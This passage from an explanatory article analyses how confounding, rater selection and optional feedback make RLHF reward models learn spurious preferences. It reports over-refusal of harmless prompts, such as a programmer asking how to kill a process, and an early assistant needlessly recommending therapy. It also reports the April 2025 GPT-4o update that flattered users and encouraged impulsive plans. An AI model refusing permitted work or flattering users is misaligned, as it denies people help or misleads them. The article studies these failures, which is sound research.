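$$w_c\,\mathbb{E}[d_c^2] + w_s\,\mathbb{E}[d_c d_s] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d_c], \qquad w_c\,\mathbb{E}[d_c d_s] + w_s\,\mathbb{E}[d_s^2] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d_s]$$

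Solving for the spurious weight gives

$$w_s = 2\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_s] - \mathbb{E}[d_c d_s]\,\mathbb{E}[d_c]}{\mathbb{E}[d_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_s^2] - \mathbb{E}[d_c d_s]^2}$$

The numerator contains both channels. The $\mathbb{E}[d_s]$ term is the mean spurious bias. If winners have more of the spurious feature on average, training rewards that feature. The $\mathbb{E}[d_c d_s]$ term is the leakage from causal to spurious features. It can produce a spurious weight even when winners and losers have the same average amount of the spurious feature, because the two features vary together across pairs.

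Under the paper's theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either quantity is nonzero. "Generically" excludes cases where the two terms cancel exactly, on the assumption that they are vanishingly rare. But the terms do cancel in the favorable case described earlier. In the screened example, with polish as the spurious feature, $\mathbb{E}[d_c^2] = 0.44$, $\mathbb{E}[d_s] = -0.17$, $\mathbb{E}[d_c d_s] = -0.22$ and $\mathbb{E}[d_c] = 0.34$. Both products in the numerator are −0.075, so the weight on polish is zero. More generally, the terms always cancel if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with small reward differences, ignore the spurious feature and judge only by features the model can read, because winners then have more of the spurious feature only to the extent that it accompanies the causal one. A correlation in the pairs alone therefore does not make a correctly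 specified model put weight on the spurious feature.

The balance no longer holds if the model has no access to correctness. Then only the mean bias remains, and the formula gives polish a weight of $2 \times (-0.169)/0.444 \approx -0.76$, close to the exact −0.80. Discarding examples based on their labels also disrupts the balance, because this changes which response wins on average.

Stopping too early has a similar effect. The first training step moves the weights in proportion to the average differences, which here are 0.34 for correctness and −0.17 for polish. The model therefore penalises polish at first, and later training has to correct this. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the labels depended only on causal features, but these were correlated with spurious ones. The weights on the spurious features overshot the values that the linear theory predicted, then drifted down, but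 were still too high after 15,000 steps.

A spurious weight does no harm while the spurious feature behaves as it did in training. If that behaviour changes, performance drops. The paper splits this drop into a part due to limited data, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part due to the shift, which does not. Its proposed remedy, covered in the section on prevention, is to add pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features.

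### What the log-linear assumption limits

The formula is reliable only for small margins because it replaces the curve $\sigma(m)$ with a straight line. The resulting error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 but reaches 0.12 at a margin of 2, so the formula is unreliable for a reward model that is confident about many of its pairs. The theory also assumes that the features are given and that each is either causal or spurious. A neural network has to learn its own features from the text, and it may learn to detect polish more easily than correctness.

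Moya and colleagues therefore tested whether the same pattern appears without these assumptions. They first gave a small neural network features that a fixed random transformation had scrambled together. When the spurious correlation reversed, the network's accuracy fell to about 25%, well below chance.

They then trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 5,000 synthetic comparisons between hotels. The labels depended on attributes such as price, distance and star rating. Building age, lobby size and number of employees were irrelevant but strongly correlated with a hotel's true quality. The model picked the better hotel in 92% of new pairs like those in training, in 74% when the irrelevant attributes were no longer correlated with quality, and in 64% when the correlation was reversed.

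The hotel labels did not depend on the irrelevant attributes, so the result is strong evidence that a correlation among the inputs can mislead a language model even when the labels are sound. It doesn't show that the two channels in the formula were responsible. Very few pairs broke the correlation between quality and the irrelevant attributes, so limited data could have produced the same result, as in the UltraFeedback experiment.

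The formula also fails when two features always differ together, because its denominator is then zero. The paper gives a small reward-model example in which a causal feature and a spurious one change only in the same comparison. The data determine the sum of their weights but not how it is divided between them. Gradient descent starting from zero weights gives each feature half of the sum, and collecting more of the same pairs doesn't change the split.

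## What happens when people rate answers to their own prompts?

Many developers let a person type a question, show them two answers and record which one they pick. This is cheap and the questions are realistic, but one fact about the person can then influence both the text in a record and its label. In the example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts' training leads them both to ask specialised questions and to prefer answers that use jargon.

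Suppose half of the users are experts. Given one answer full of jargon and one plain answer, experts pick the jargon 80% of the time and everyone else picks it 30% of the time. If both groups rated the same pairs, jargon would win 55% of comparisons. But such pairs come mostly from specialised questions, so experts supply, say, 80% of them. Jargon then wins

$$0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 70\%$$

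of the recorded comparisons. A reward model that could see only jargon would give it a bonus of 0.85, the same as in the earlier length example. For the non-experts, the correct value is −0.85.

Real reward models also take the prompt as input, so they might learn to reward jargon only for specialised questions. That would help someone asking about a cold, but not a patient with a rare disease who asks a specialised question and wants a plain answer. The prompt may not show who wrote it, and if experts write 90% of the specialised questions, jargon wins 75% of those comparisons.

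### Confounding without any discarded records

Expertise is a confounder here. No collider is involved, because every user in the example finished every comparison and the developer kept all the records.

Correcting the problem therefore requires information about the people in the data, whereas correcting for a collider would require the missing records. A developer who knew which users were experts could analyse the groups separately and recover the 80% and the 30%. This works only if there is overlap within each group, meaning that non-experts also sometimes rate answers to specialised questions.

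Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the confounding, but the two groups would still disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The paper proves that standard training on evenly sampled pairs ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. In the medical example, random assignment would lower jargon's win rate to 55% and its bonus to 0.20, but non-experts would still get more jargon than they want.

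Developers still collect feedback from people's own conversations. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on how users react to a chatbot's replies, counting a message such as "Thanks, this solves it" as clear satisfaction. A user who asks for something dangerous will probably be annoyed by a refusal, so the user's aim shapes both the request and the reaction. The project uses a separate AI model to check whether each refusal was justified. This addresses one confounder the developers knew about, but it wouldn't correct for users' expertise.

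### How HH-RLHF tied prompts to objectives

In HH-RLHF, the confounder was the task that Anthropic gave its raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpful subset, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless subset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply, and training then treated the other reply as the preferred one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

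The task therefore determined what workers wrote as well as how they judged the replies. It also shaped the later turns, because each conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked. Helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues came to regard having red-teaming workers pick the worse reply as a mistake, because it gave their models no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests after the first turn. They advised others to have users pick the better reply instead.

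Annotators in this dataset judged red-teaming conversations only by harmlessness and ordinary requests only by helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward models trained on both subsets identified the type of prompt and applied the matching standard, even though the data did not include labels for the standard.

To break the link, the team had GPT-3.5 label comparisons by the opposite objective, using instructions based on those given to the original workers. As a check, they also had it label some comparisons by the original objective. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers.

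### Training with more and less confounding

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these synthetic labels to vary the strength of the confounding. Let $C$ be the objective behind a label, and let $\text{type}(X)$ be the subset that the prompt came from. They define

$$\rho = P(\text{type}(X) = C)$$

The six training sets each contain 30,000 comparisons, half labeled for each objective, with $\rho$ ranging from 0.5 to 1. At $\rho = 1$, every label's objective matches its prompt type, as in the original HH-RLHF. At $\rho = 0.5$, the prompt type does not predict the objective. The reward models received the objective for each comparison but not the prompt type.

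As in the UltraFeedback experiment, all three architectures start from Llama-3-8B's representation of the text. The base model adds the objective to this representation and passes both through one small network, which outputs a reward. The multihead model first converts the text into a shared internal representation without using the objective, then uses separate output networks, or heads, for helpfulness and harmlessness.

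The adversarial model adds a third network, the adversary, which tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training adjusts the adversary to make its prediction error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, as small as possible. It adjusts the shared network and the two heads to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. This pushes the shared network to make the adversary fail without losing too much accuracy on preferences. The objective correlates with the prompt type in training, so a representation that hides the objective should also hide the prompt type. The heads then have to rely on other features.

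The test comparisons were new to the models. Some matched prompt type and objective, and others did not.

| Share of training labels that match the prompt type | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
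| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When the match was perfect, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Learning about helpfulness from ordinary requests barely helped them judge it in red-teaming conversations. A developer who tested only on data collected the same way would have missed this, because accuracy on matched comparisons was highest when the confounding was strong.

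Every model did better when matching was lower. The adversary helped most when matching was high but not perfect. At 90% matching, only 3,000 of the 30,000 training comparisons were mismatched, yet the adversarial model reached 58.9%, slightly more than the base model reached with 9,000 mismatched comparisons. The multihead design alone helped less when confounding was strong. It beat the base model by 2.9 points with no confounding and by 0.4 points at 90%, but scored below it at 100%.

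At 100%, the adversarial model did worst of the three. Hiding the prompt type cannot show how people focused on helpfulness would judge replies to a red-teamer. They might want full compliance or consider a refusal the most helpful reply, and the training data would look the same either way. The adversary could even remove information the heads need, since whether a reply is harmful often depends on the request. A few mismatched comparisons let the model learn which information about the prompt matters to each objective, which can't be learned without them under any architecture.

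The experiment may exaggerate the failure because people labelled the matched comparisons and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones. At a perfect match, the models trained only on human labels, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect the change of labeller. The adversarial model did 2.6 points worse on mismatched comparisons even without confounding, and 14.9 points worse at a perfect match. We can't tell from the experiment how much of that increase came from the new labeller.

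In another respect, the experiment was easier than real data collection because the models were given the objective behind every label. Developers who gather feedback from ordinary users rarely know what each user was trying to do. The adversarial method cannot use such data without changes, because the adversary learns from recorded objectives.

### Prompts gathered for a single purpose

The link between prompt type and objective in HH-RLHF is partly useful. Most developers want a reward model that favors helpful answers to ordinary requests and cautious answers to dangerous ones, and Bai and colleagues report that models trained on both subsets learned roughly this. But the link can cause errors on harmless prompts that resemble the red-teaming ones.

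For example, suppose the word "kill" appears in 1,000 prompts. Of these, 950 come from red-teamers, and raters prefer a refusal in 90% of them. The other 50 are harmless, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process, and raters prefer a refusal in only 10%. Overall, refusals win 86% of the comparisons. A reward model that relied on the word would favor refusing the programmer. The labels are all sound, but overlap is poor because the data contain few harmless prompts with alarming words.

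An early version of Anthropic's assistant behaved consistently with this account. Bai and colleagues describe policies that gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" was enough to score well on red-teaming prompts, and it was easier to learn than being helpful. Using more helpfulness prompts in the final training stage partly solved the problem. These findings don't show whether particular words triggered the replies.

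In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that eight language models had refused and replaced one word in each with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word their method had identified as unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points. The models reacted to individual words, but the researchers did not examine where the models had learned to do so.

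Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned language models to refuse harmful requests, then had GPT-4o rewrite those requests to remove the harm but keep the rest of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of the rewritten requests before training and 71% after training that also included harmless prompts with helpful answers. When the team reworded the requests to be less and less like the originals, the rate fell in steps to 45%, which suggests that the model had partly learned to refuse the harmless wording.

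They also compared two sets of harmless training prompts. When trained with about 22,000 general instructions, the model still refused 57% of the prompts in a benchmark of ordinary user questions. When trained with only 248 prompts built from the wording of the harmful requests, it refused 21%. This weakened protection somewhat, as the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Wording can't explain all of the improvement, because the model trained with general instructions also refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which contain little that sounds harmful, and the matched prompts cut this to 1%. Some of the improvement must have come from reducing a general tendency to refuse.

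The form of the refusals may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits safety-training answers into a refusal statement and an explanation of the reasons. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and rarely made models less safe, while stock refusal phrases encouraged models to rely on superficial cues.

All of these experiments tested language models. The closest evidence on reward models comes from Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on the helpful subset of HH-RLHF, the harmless subset, or both. One of their tests used XSTest, a benchmark that pairs safe prompts containing sensitive keywords with unsafe prompts (*CourtGuard*, 2026).

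| Training data | Safe prompts where the answer scored higher | Unsafe prompts where the refusal scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful subset | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Both subsets | 63.9% | 86.1% |
| Harmless subset | 5.8% | 98.7% |

Models trained only on the harmless subset favored refusal for almost all prompts, so they can't have been reacting mainly to keywords. Models trained on both subsets distinguished safe prompts from unsafe ones, but they wrongly favored refusal for 36% of the safe prompts, compared with 9% for models trained on the helpful subset. Adding the red-teaming data therefore made reward models more likely to favor refusing safe requests that sound dangerous. Tanwar and Atanasova did not vary the wording while keeping the request the same, so the idea that reward models learn to reward refusal when a prompt contains particular words remains a hypothesis. One could test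 it directly by training two reward models on data that differ only in whether harmless prompts contain alarming words, then swapping those words for synonyms and comparing the scores.

Another explanation is that the problem begins before models see any safety data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) argues that after their initial training on text, language models already represent seemingly toxic and truly toxic prompts as similar, so learning to refuse one kind spreads to the other. The two explanations could both be true, since a prompt pool with few harmless lookalikes would not correct this similarity. Both also predict that adding matched harmless prompts will help, so the success of that method doesn't decide between them.

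Some developers now include the missing prompts on purpose. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) assembled 58,272 preference pairs for the language model Apertus. In 53,184 of them, the prompt was harmless, the chosen response was a helpful answer, and the rejected response was an unnecessary refusal. Some of these harmless prompts were wrapped in the kind of text that attackers use to get around safety training, so the wrapping alone no longer indicated that a refusal should win. Only 5,088 pairs had harmful prompts, because each pair required the model to have complied at least once, and it never complied with most harmful prompts.

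## How do recruitment, screening and optional feedback shape the ratings?

Developers hire some of the people who rate answers, while others are users who choose whether to click a feedback button. In both cases, the people whose ratings enter the dataset may judge differently from those whose ratings don't, even if the prompts are well balanced.

### Recruitment in waves

A large dataset can take months to collect, and the raters may change during that time. Suppose contractors hired in spring compare answers to coding questions, and contractors hired in autumn compare pieces of writing. The spring group picks the version with bullet points 70% of the time, and the autumn group 40% of the time. A reward model will learn a bonus of 0.85 for bullet points in coding answers and a penalty of 0.41 for them in writing.

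That may be what people want, since lists suit some tasks better than others, or the two groups may have different tastes and each would have voted the same way on any task. In the second case, a mixed group would have picked bullet points 55% of the time for both tasks, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.20. No rater judged both kinds of prompt, so the data fit either explanation. Having the autumn group re-rate some of the spring pairs would show which explanation is right. Without this check, a reward model may learn the habits of raters from one recruitment wave, as a later section discusses.

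The instructions given to raters and the models they rate can also change during a project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. The team kept revising its instructions to raters. Most of the responses the raters compared came from versions of the model trained on human demonstrations, and some came from later versions trained with reinforcement learning. If the raters' standards drifted over the same period, that drift would correlate with the change of model.

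### Screening for agreement with researchers

OpenAI's 2022 procedure also shows how screening can shape a pool of raters. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for. The final choice was subjective, but the team looked for roughly 75% agreement on both flags and rankings, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the replies.

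Suppose researchers apply such a cutoff to a test of 100 comparisons. In 40 of them, one answer is heavily hedged and the other is direct, and the researchers always prefer the hedged one. Half of the candidates also like hedging and pick the hedged answer 85% of the time, while the other half prefer directness and pick the hedged answer 40% of the time. On the remaining 60 comparisons, every candidate agrees with the researchers 85% of the time. Candidates who like hedging therefore agree with the researchers on about 85 of the 100 comparisons and nearly always pass, while those who prefer directness agree on about 67 and nearly always fail.

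The hedged answer would win 62.5% of comparisons among all candidates, for a bonus of 0.51, but it wins 85% among those who pass the screen, for a bonus of 1.73. The screen runs before anyone labels a training pair, but it works like label-dependent selection because a candidate's taste affects both the test result and every later label.

To check how far their results depended on the raters they had hired, Ouyang and colleagues recruited a separate group from the same vendors without screening them. The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. This is reassuring, but the comparison could miss differences in taste, since the screened raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time, and people with quite different tastes can agree when one answer is much better. The unscreened raters also agreed with one another slightly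 more often (77%) than the screened ones (73%), so screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually like-minded group.

The team also divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of raters in the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy. The small gap suggests that individual quirks mattered little within the pool, but this experiment can't show what the people who failed the screen would have chosen. To find out, researchers would need to ask both accepted and rejected candidates to rate the same pairs, then train a reward model on each set of labels.

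InstructGPT hedged too much, sometimes giving several possible answers to a simple question with one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came partly from their instructions, which told raters to reward epistemic humility. They did not test this explanation, and screening could have had the same effect.

### Recording who the raters are

Developers can only look for such effects if they know which rater gave each label. They can't do this with HH-RLHF, because its public release does not separate the labels by rater. The dataset had 115 raters, and 28 of them supplied most of the labels. Two later datasets recruited more widely and kept track of individual raters.

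Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* over one month through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. For the UK and the US, they used samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific's workers in other countries are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the team opened a separate study for each of 33 countries and set quotas to give each world region a similar number of participants.

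Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then talked to 21 language models about topics of their choice and scored the answers. An anonymous ID links every score to the participant's survey. Quotas can't change who signs up for online work, though, and the participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

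PRISM lets researchers measure the link between people and prompts that the previous section described. For example, older participants brought up elections and travel more than younger ones, and people in the US asked about abortion more than people in any other region. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. But the groups overlapped a great deal. In 84% of clusters of similar prompts, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as diverse as a random sample would be.

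Kirk and colleagues also simulated a developer who picks one model for everyone based on the scores of 100 people. In the US sample, asking only men tended to select a model that the population liked less than the one a representative group chose. Asking only white participants slightly raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it among non-white people, so an overall average can hide how a narrow pool affects a minority.

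*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the other dataset, Community Alignment, which has 3,603 paid raters from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. All of them went through a training phase and attention tests, and people audited the raters' written explanations. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to estimate one person's tastes.

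Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people rated. Sharing prompts removes the confounding between raters and prompts, but only in the first turn, because raters wrote their own messages after that. Shared prompts may also change how people judge. Zhang and colleagues warned that respondents in a separate survey of 15,000 people might have used different criteria if they had asked their own questions.

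### Whose preferences should the ratings reflect?

The test for spuriousness holds people's preferences fixed but does not specify which people. In the screening example, the researchers and half of the candidates like hedging, and the other half do not. Whether the bonus of 1.73 is a mistake therefore depends on whom the raters are supposed to represent.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to look at. Under the evidence model, they provide information about something independent of the developer, such as a fact or a community's views. Under the authority model, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves, whether or not the developer agrees.

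If the raters extend the researchers' judgement, the screen correctly removed people who would have introduced errors, and the preference for hedging is signal. If the raters are evidence of what all the candidates want, or have authority as their representatives, the bonus should have been 0.51 and the rest is spurious. If the question is whether a drug dosage is correct, raters' tastes are irrelevant, and the developer should recruit people who know about medicine.

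Coyne argues that developers should choose raters' role separately for each kind of judgement. A company may reasonably impose its own taste in tone, but it should consult the community about what is offensive, and a representative group about how to handle political controversies. The same pool of raters could then suit one label but be biased for another. In quality checks, disagreement among raters may indicate error if they are supposed to apply company policy, but it is part of what a developer wants to measure if they represent a divided public.

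InstructGPT mostly fits the extension model, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences. But they also asked candidates which cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech for, which suggests they wanted knowledge they lacked. The agreement test works against this, because a candidate who recognises an insult that the researchers missed loses points for it. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat.

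Even a developer who only wants raters who share its own judgement can end up with a biased pool, because an average agreement rate doesn't show where the disagreements are. A candidate who agrees with the researchers on 90% of 80 ordinary comparisons and 15% of 20 medical ones scores 75% overall. They could pass the screen and then usually reverse the researchers' preferences on medical questions.

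### Could working conditions shift the labels?

The same rater may also judge differently after hours of reading distressing material. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained strain could lead raters to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over answers that move on to advice. By the test used here, the resulting correlation would be spurious if it disappeared under better working conditions.

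The arithmetic is simple. Let $p_0$ be the probability that unstrained raters prefer the comforting answer, $f$ the share of labels that come from strained raters, and $\delta$ the amount by which strain raises the probability. The average probability in the data is then

$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by 0.15 in those labels, a comforting answer that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. A reward model that fits this rate exactly gives the comforting answer a bonus of $\log(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$.

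Policy training can magnify the effect, especially when $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is small. A policy that started out writing both kinds of answer equally often would write the comforting one 56% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 77% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

More raters would not remove the shift, which would cancel out only if strain pushed different people in opposite directions. Shared working conditions add a separate problem, because people who see the same material on the same schedule may make similar errors. For groups of $n$ raters whose labels have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by

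$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. This leaves the three-point shift unchanged but makes it harder to detect, because the standard error of a 50% win rate is 7.2 points with 48 independent raters, compared with 1.6 points with 1,000. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't help detect the shift either, because strained colleagues may agree on the shifted answer.

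The calculation is sound, but these numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured $f$, $\delta$ or $\rho$ for preference raters, so rater state bias is still only a plausible hypothesis. Psychological strain is well documented among content moderators and people who label harmful text, and some companies hire for both kinds of work through the same vendors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference rating is limited. They propose an audit of the language that models use in response to distress, but they have not reported results, and such an audit could not show that rater strain was the cause. They also suggest a stronger test, with ethical review, in which the same people would judge matched pairs under neutral and stressful conditions.

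### Users who choose whether to respond

With thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, users decide whether to report how they feel. Suppose a chatbot serves speakers of two languages, and 80% of the users in each group are satisfied. In the first group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to give feedback, so 80% of the clicks are positive. In the second group, satisfied users click 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 8%, so only half of the clicks are positive.

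Out of 1,000 users in the second group, 800 are satisfied and give 16 thumbs-up. The other 200 are dissatisfied and give 16 thumbs-down. Recorded approval is therefore 50%, even though the two groups are equally happy. A reward model trained to predict the clicks will score answers in the second language lower by

$$\log\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \log\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 1.39$$

This equals $\log(8/2)$, the selection term from the earlier formula for label-dependent selection. The developer can't detect the error from the clicks alone, because the expected counts would be the same if half the users were satisfied and both groups clicked at a rate of 3.2%: 16 thumbs-up, 16 thumbs-down and 968 users who gave no feedback. Inverse probability weighting, covered in the section on prevention, could correct the figure, but only if the developer knew the two click rates.

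Language now predicts reward, but this doesn't always affect the policy. Policy training compares possible answers to the same prompt, so a penalty that depends only on the language of the prompt cancels out. The penalty can affect the policy if the reward model attaches it to the language of the answer instead. When users always get answers in the language they wrote in, the data can't prevent this, because the prompt and answer languages never differ.

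With $\beta = 0.5$, a penalty of 1.39 divides the odds of answering in the second language by 16. If the starting model answered speakers of that language in their own language 90% of the time, the trained policy would do so only 36% of the time. Most of these users liked those answers, but they would get fewer of them because they hadn't clicked to give feedback.

### Estimating what silent users think

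Some feedback records only positive signals, such as whether users copied an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a method for such data called ImplicitRM. It assumes that users copy an answer only when they both like it and are inclined to act. The records therefore fall into four groups, one for each combination of liking and inclination, and only one group produces copies.

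Let $p$ be the probability that a user likes a given answer and $t$ the probability that the user is inclined to act. If these are independent for a given text, the chance of a copy is $pt$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a user who did not copy the answer still liked it is

$$w = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

For example, if 80% of users like an answer, and 10% of those users copy it while no one else does, then 78% of the users who don't copy it still like it. Counting them all as disliking it would mislabel most of them.

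ImplicitRM trains one small network to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$. At each step, it uses the current estimates to calculate $w$ for every answer that users did not copy, and sets $w = 1$ for every copied one. It then holds the weights fixed and updates the first network to reduce

$$-w \log p - (1-w)\log(1-p)$$

The second network learns in the same way from the estimated probability that each user was inclined to act. The paper proves that the loss for $p$ is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct.

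That condition is hard to meet, because copy rates determine only the product $pt$. An answer that 80% of users like and 10% are inclined to act on has a copy rate of 8%, and so does an answer that 40% like and 20% are inclined to act on. If training starts from the first pair of values, the average weight is $0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.78 = 0.80$, so the estimate of $p$ stays at 0.80. If it starts from the second, the average weight and the estimate both stay at 0.40. Having to fit many texts at once may lead the networks to favor one solution, but the copy rates alone don't guarantee that it is the right one.

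The method performed well in simulations. The researchers took three datasets with explicit ratings and converted the ratings to "liked" or "disliked". They then hid all dislikes and all labels from users they had randomly designated as inactive, and tested how well each reward model predicted the original labels. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in those labels that the predictions explain.

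| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer treating silence as dislike. Several older methods also avoid this, and one of them, SelectMix, had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM on two of the three datasets. The benefit was largest when few satisfied users gave feedback. On UltraFeedback, the gap between ImplicitRM and the simple approach was about 0.65 when 10% of them did and 0.10 when 90% did. Policies trained with the new reward model also scored higher on safety benchmarks. For example, one model's HarmBench score rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

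Because the researchers generated the silences themselves, these results don't show how well the method works when real users stay silent for their own reasons. The method would also need changes to fit the two-language example, because it has no category for a recorded complaint and assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond to the same text. In the second language group, dissatisfied users were four times as likely to click as satisfied ones.

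### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

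OpenAI blamed a combination of changes in the update, involving user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

This could have happened without self-selection. If most users enjoy being agreed with, agreeable answers would also score higher in a survey of all users. But optional clicks could also make agreeable answers look preferred when users are equally satisfied with both kinds. Suppose a flattering answer and a frank one each satisfy 70% of users, and dissatisfied users click 4% of the time in both cases. If satisfied users click 4% of the time after flattery and 2% after frankness, recorded approval is 70% for the flattering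 answer and 54% for the frank one. OpenAI's account does not separate the two explanations, so the episode is evidence that training on user feedback can contribute to sycophancy, but not that self-selection caused it.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results were good, and the company released the update although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. If the people who clicked were unrepresentative, the same bias could have affected both the training signal and part of the test. Asking a random sample of users to rate the same answers, and getting nearly all of them to respond, would show whether the majority who didn't click shared the preferences of those who did.

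## How does the choice of responses to compare create correlations?

Even if the raters represent everyone, they can only choose between the responses a developer shows them. Most of these come from language models, and each model's responses tend to share features, such as emoji or a closing summary. If one model wins more often than another, the features typical of its responses will correlate with winning, including those that raters don't care about.

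### Three ways to build a pair

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) divides common preference datasets by where the responses come from and how the winner is chosen. In same-source datasets, one model writes both responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the better one. In mixed-source datasets with scored labels, two different models write the responses, and a reward model or judge model picks the better one. In mixed-source datasets with assumed labels, the developer uses benchmarks or public rankings to decide which model is stronger, then labels that model's response "chosen" for every prompt without comparing the responses themselves.

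Suppose a strong model is correct 80% of the time and uses emoji in 60% of its answers, while a weak model is correct 60% of the time and uses emoji in 10%. Within each model's answers, emoji and correctness are unrelated. The scored labels follow a reward that gives 2 points for correctness and 0 for emoji.

| Dataset | Correct answer beats a wrong one | Answer with emoji beats one without |
|---|---|---|
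| Same source, scored labels | 88% | 50% |
| Mixed sources, scored labels | 88% | 57% |
| Mixed sources, strong model assumed to win | 73% | 93% |

With scored labels, answers with emoji win slightly more often in mixed pairs because they probably came from the strong model, which is more often correct. The response source is a confounder here, and a reward model that recognised correctness perfectly would give emoji a weight of 0. With assumed labels, emoji predict the winner better than correctness does, so even that reward model would learn to favour emoji.

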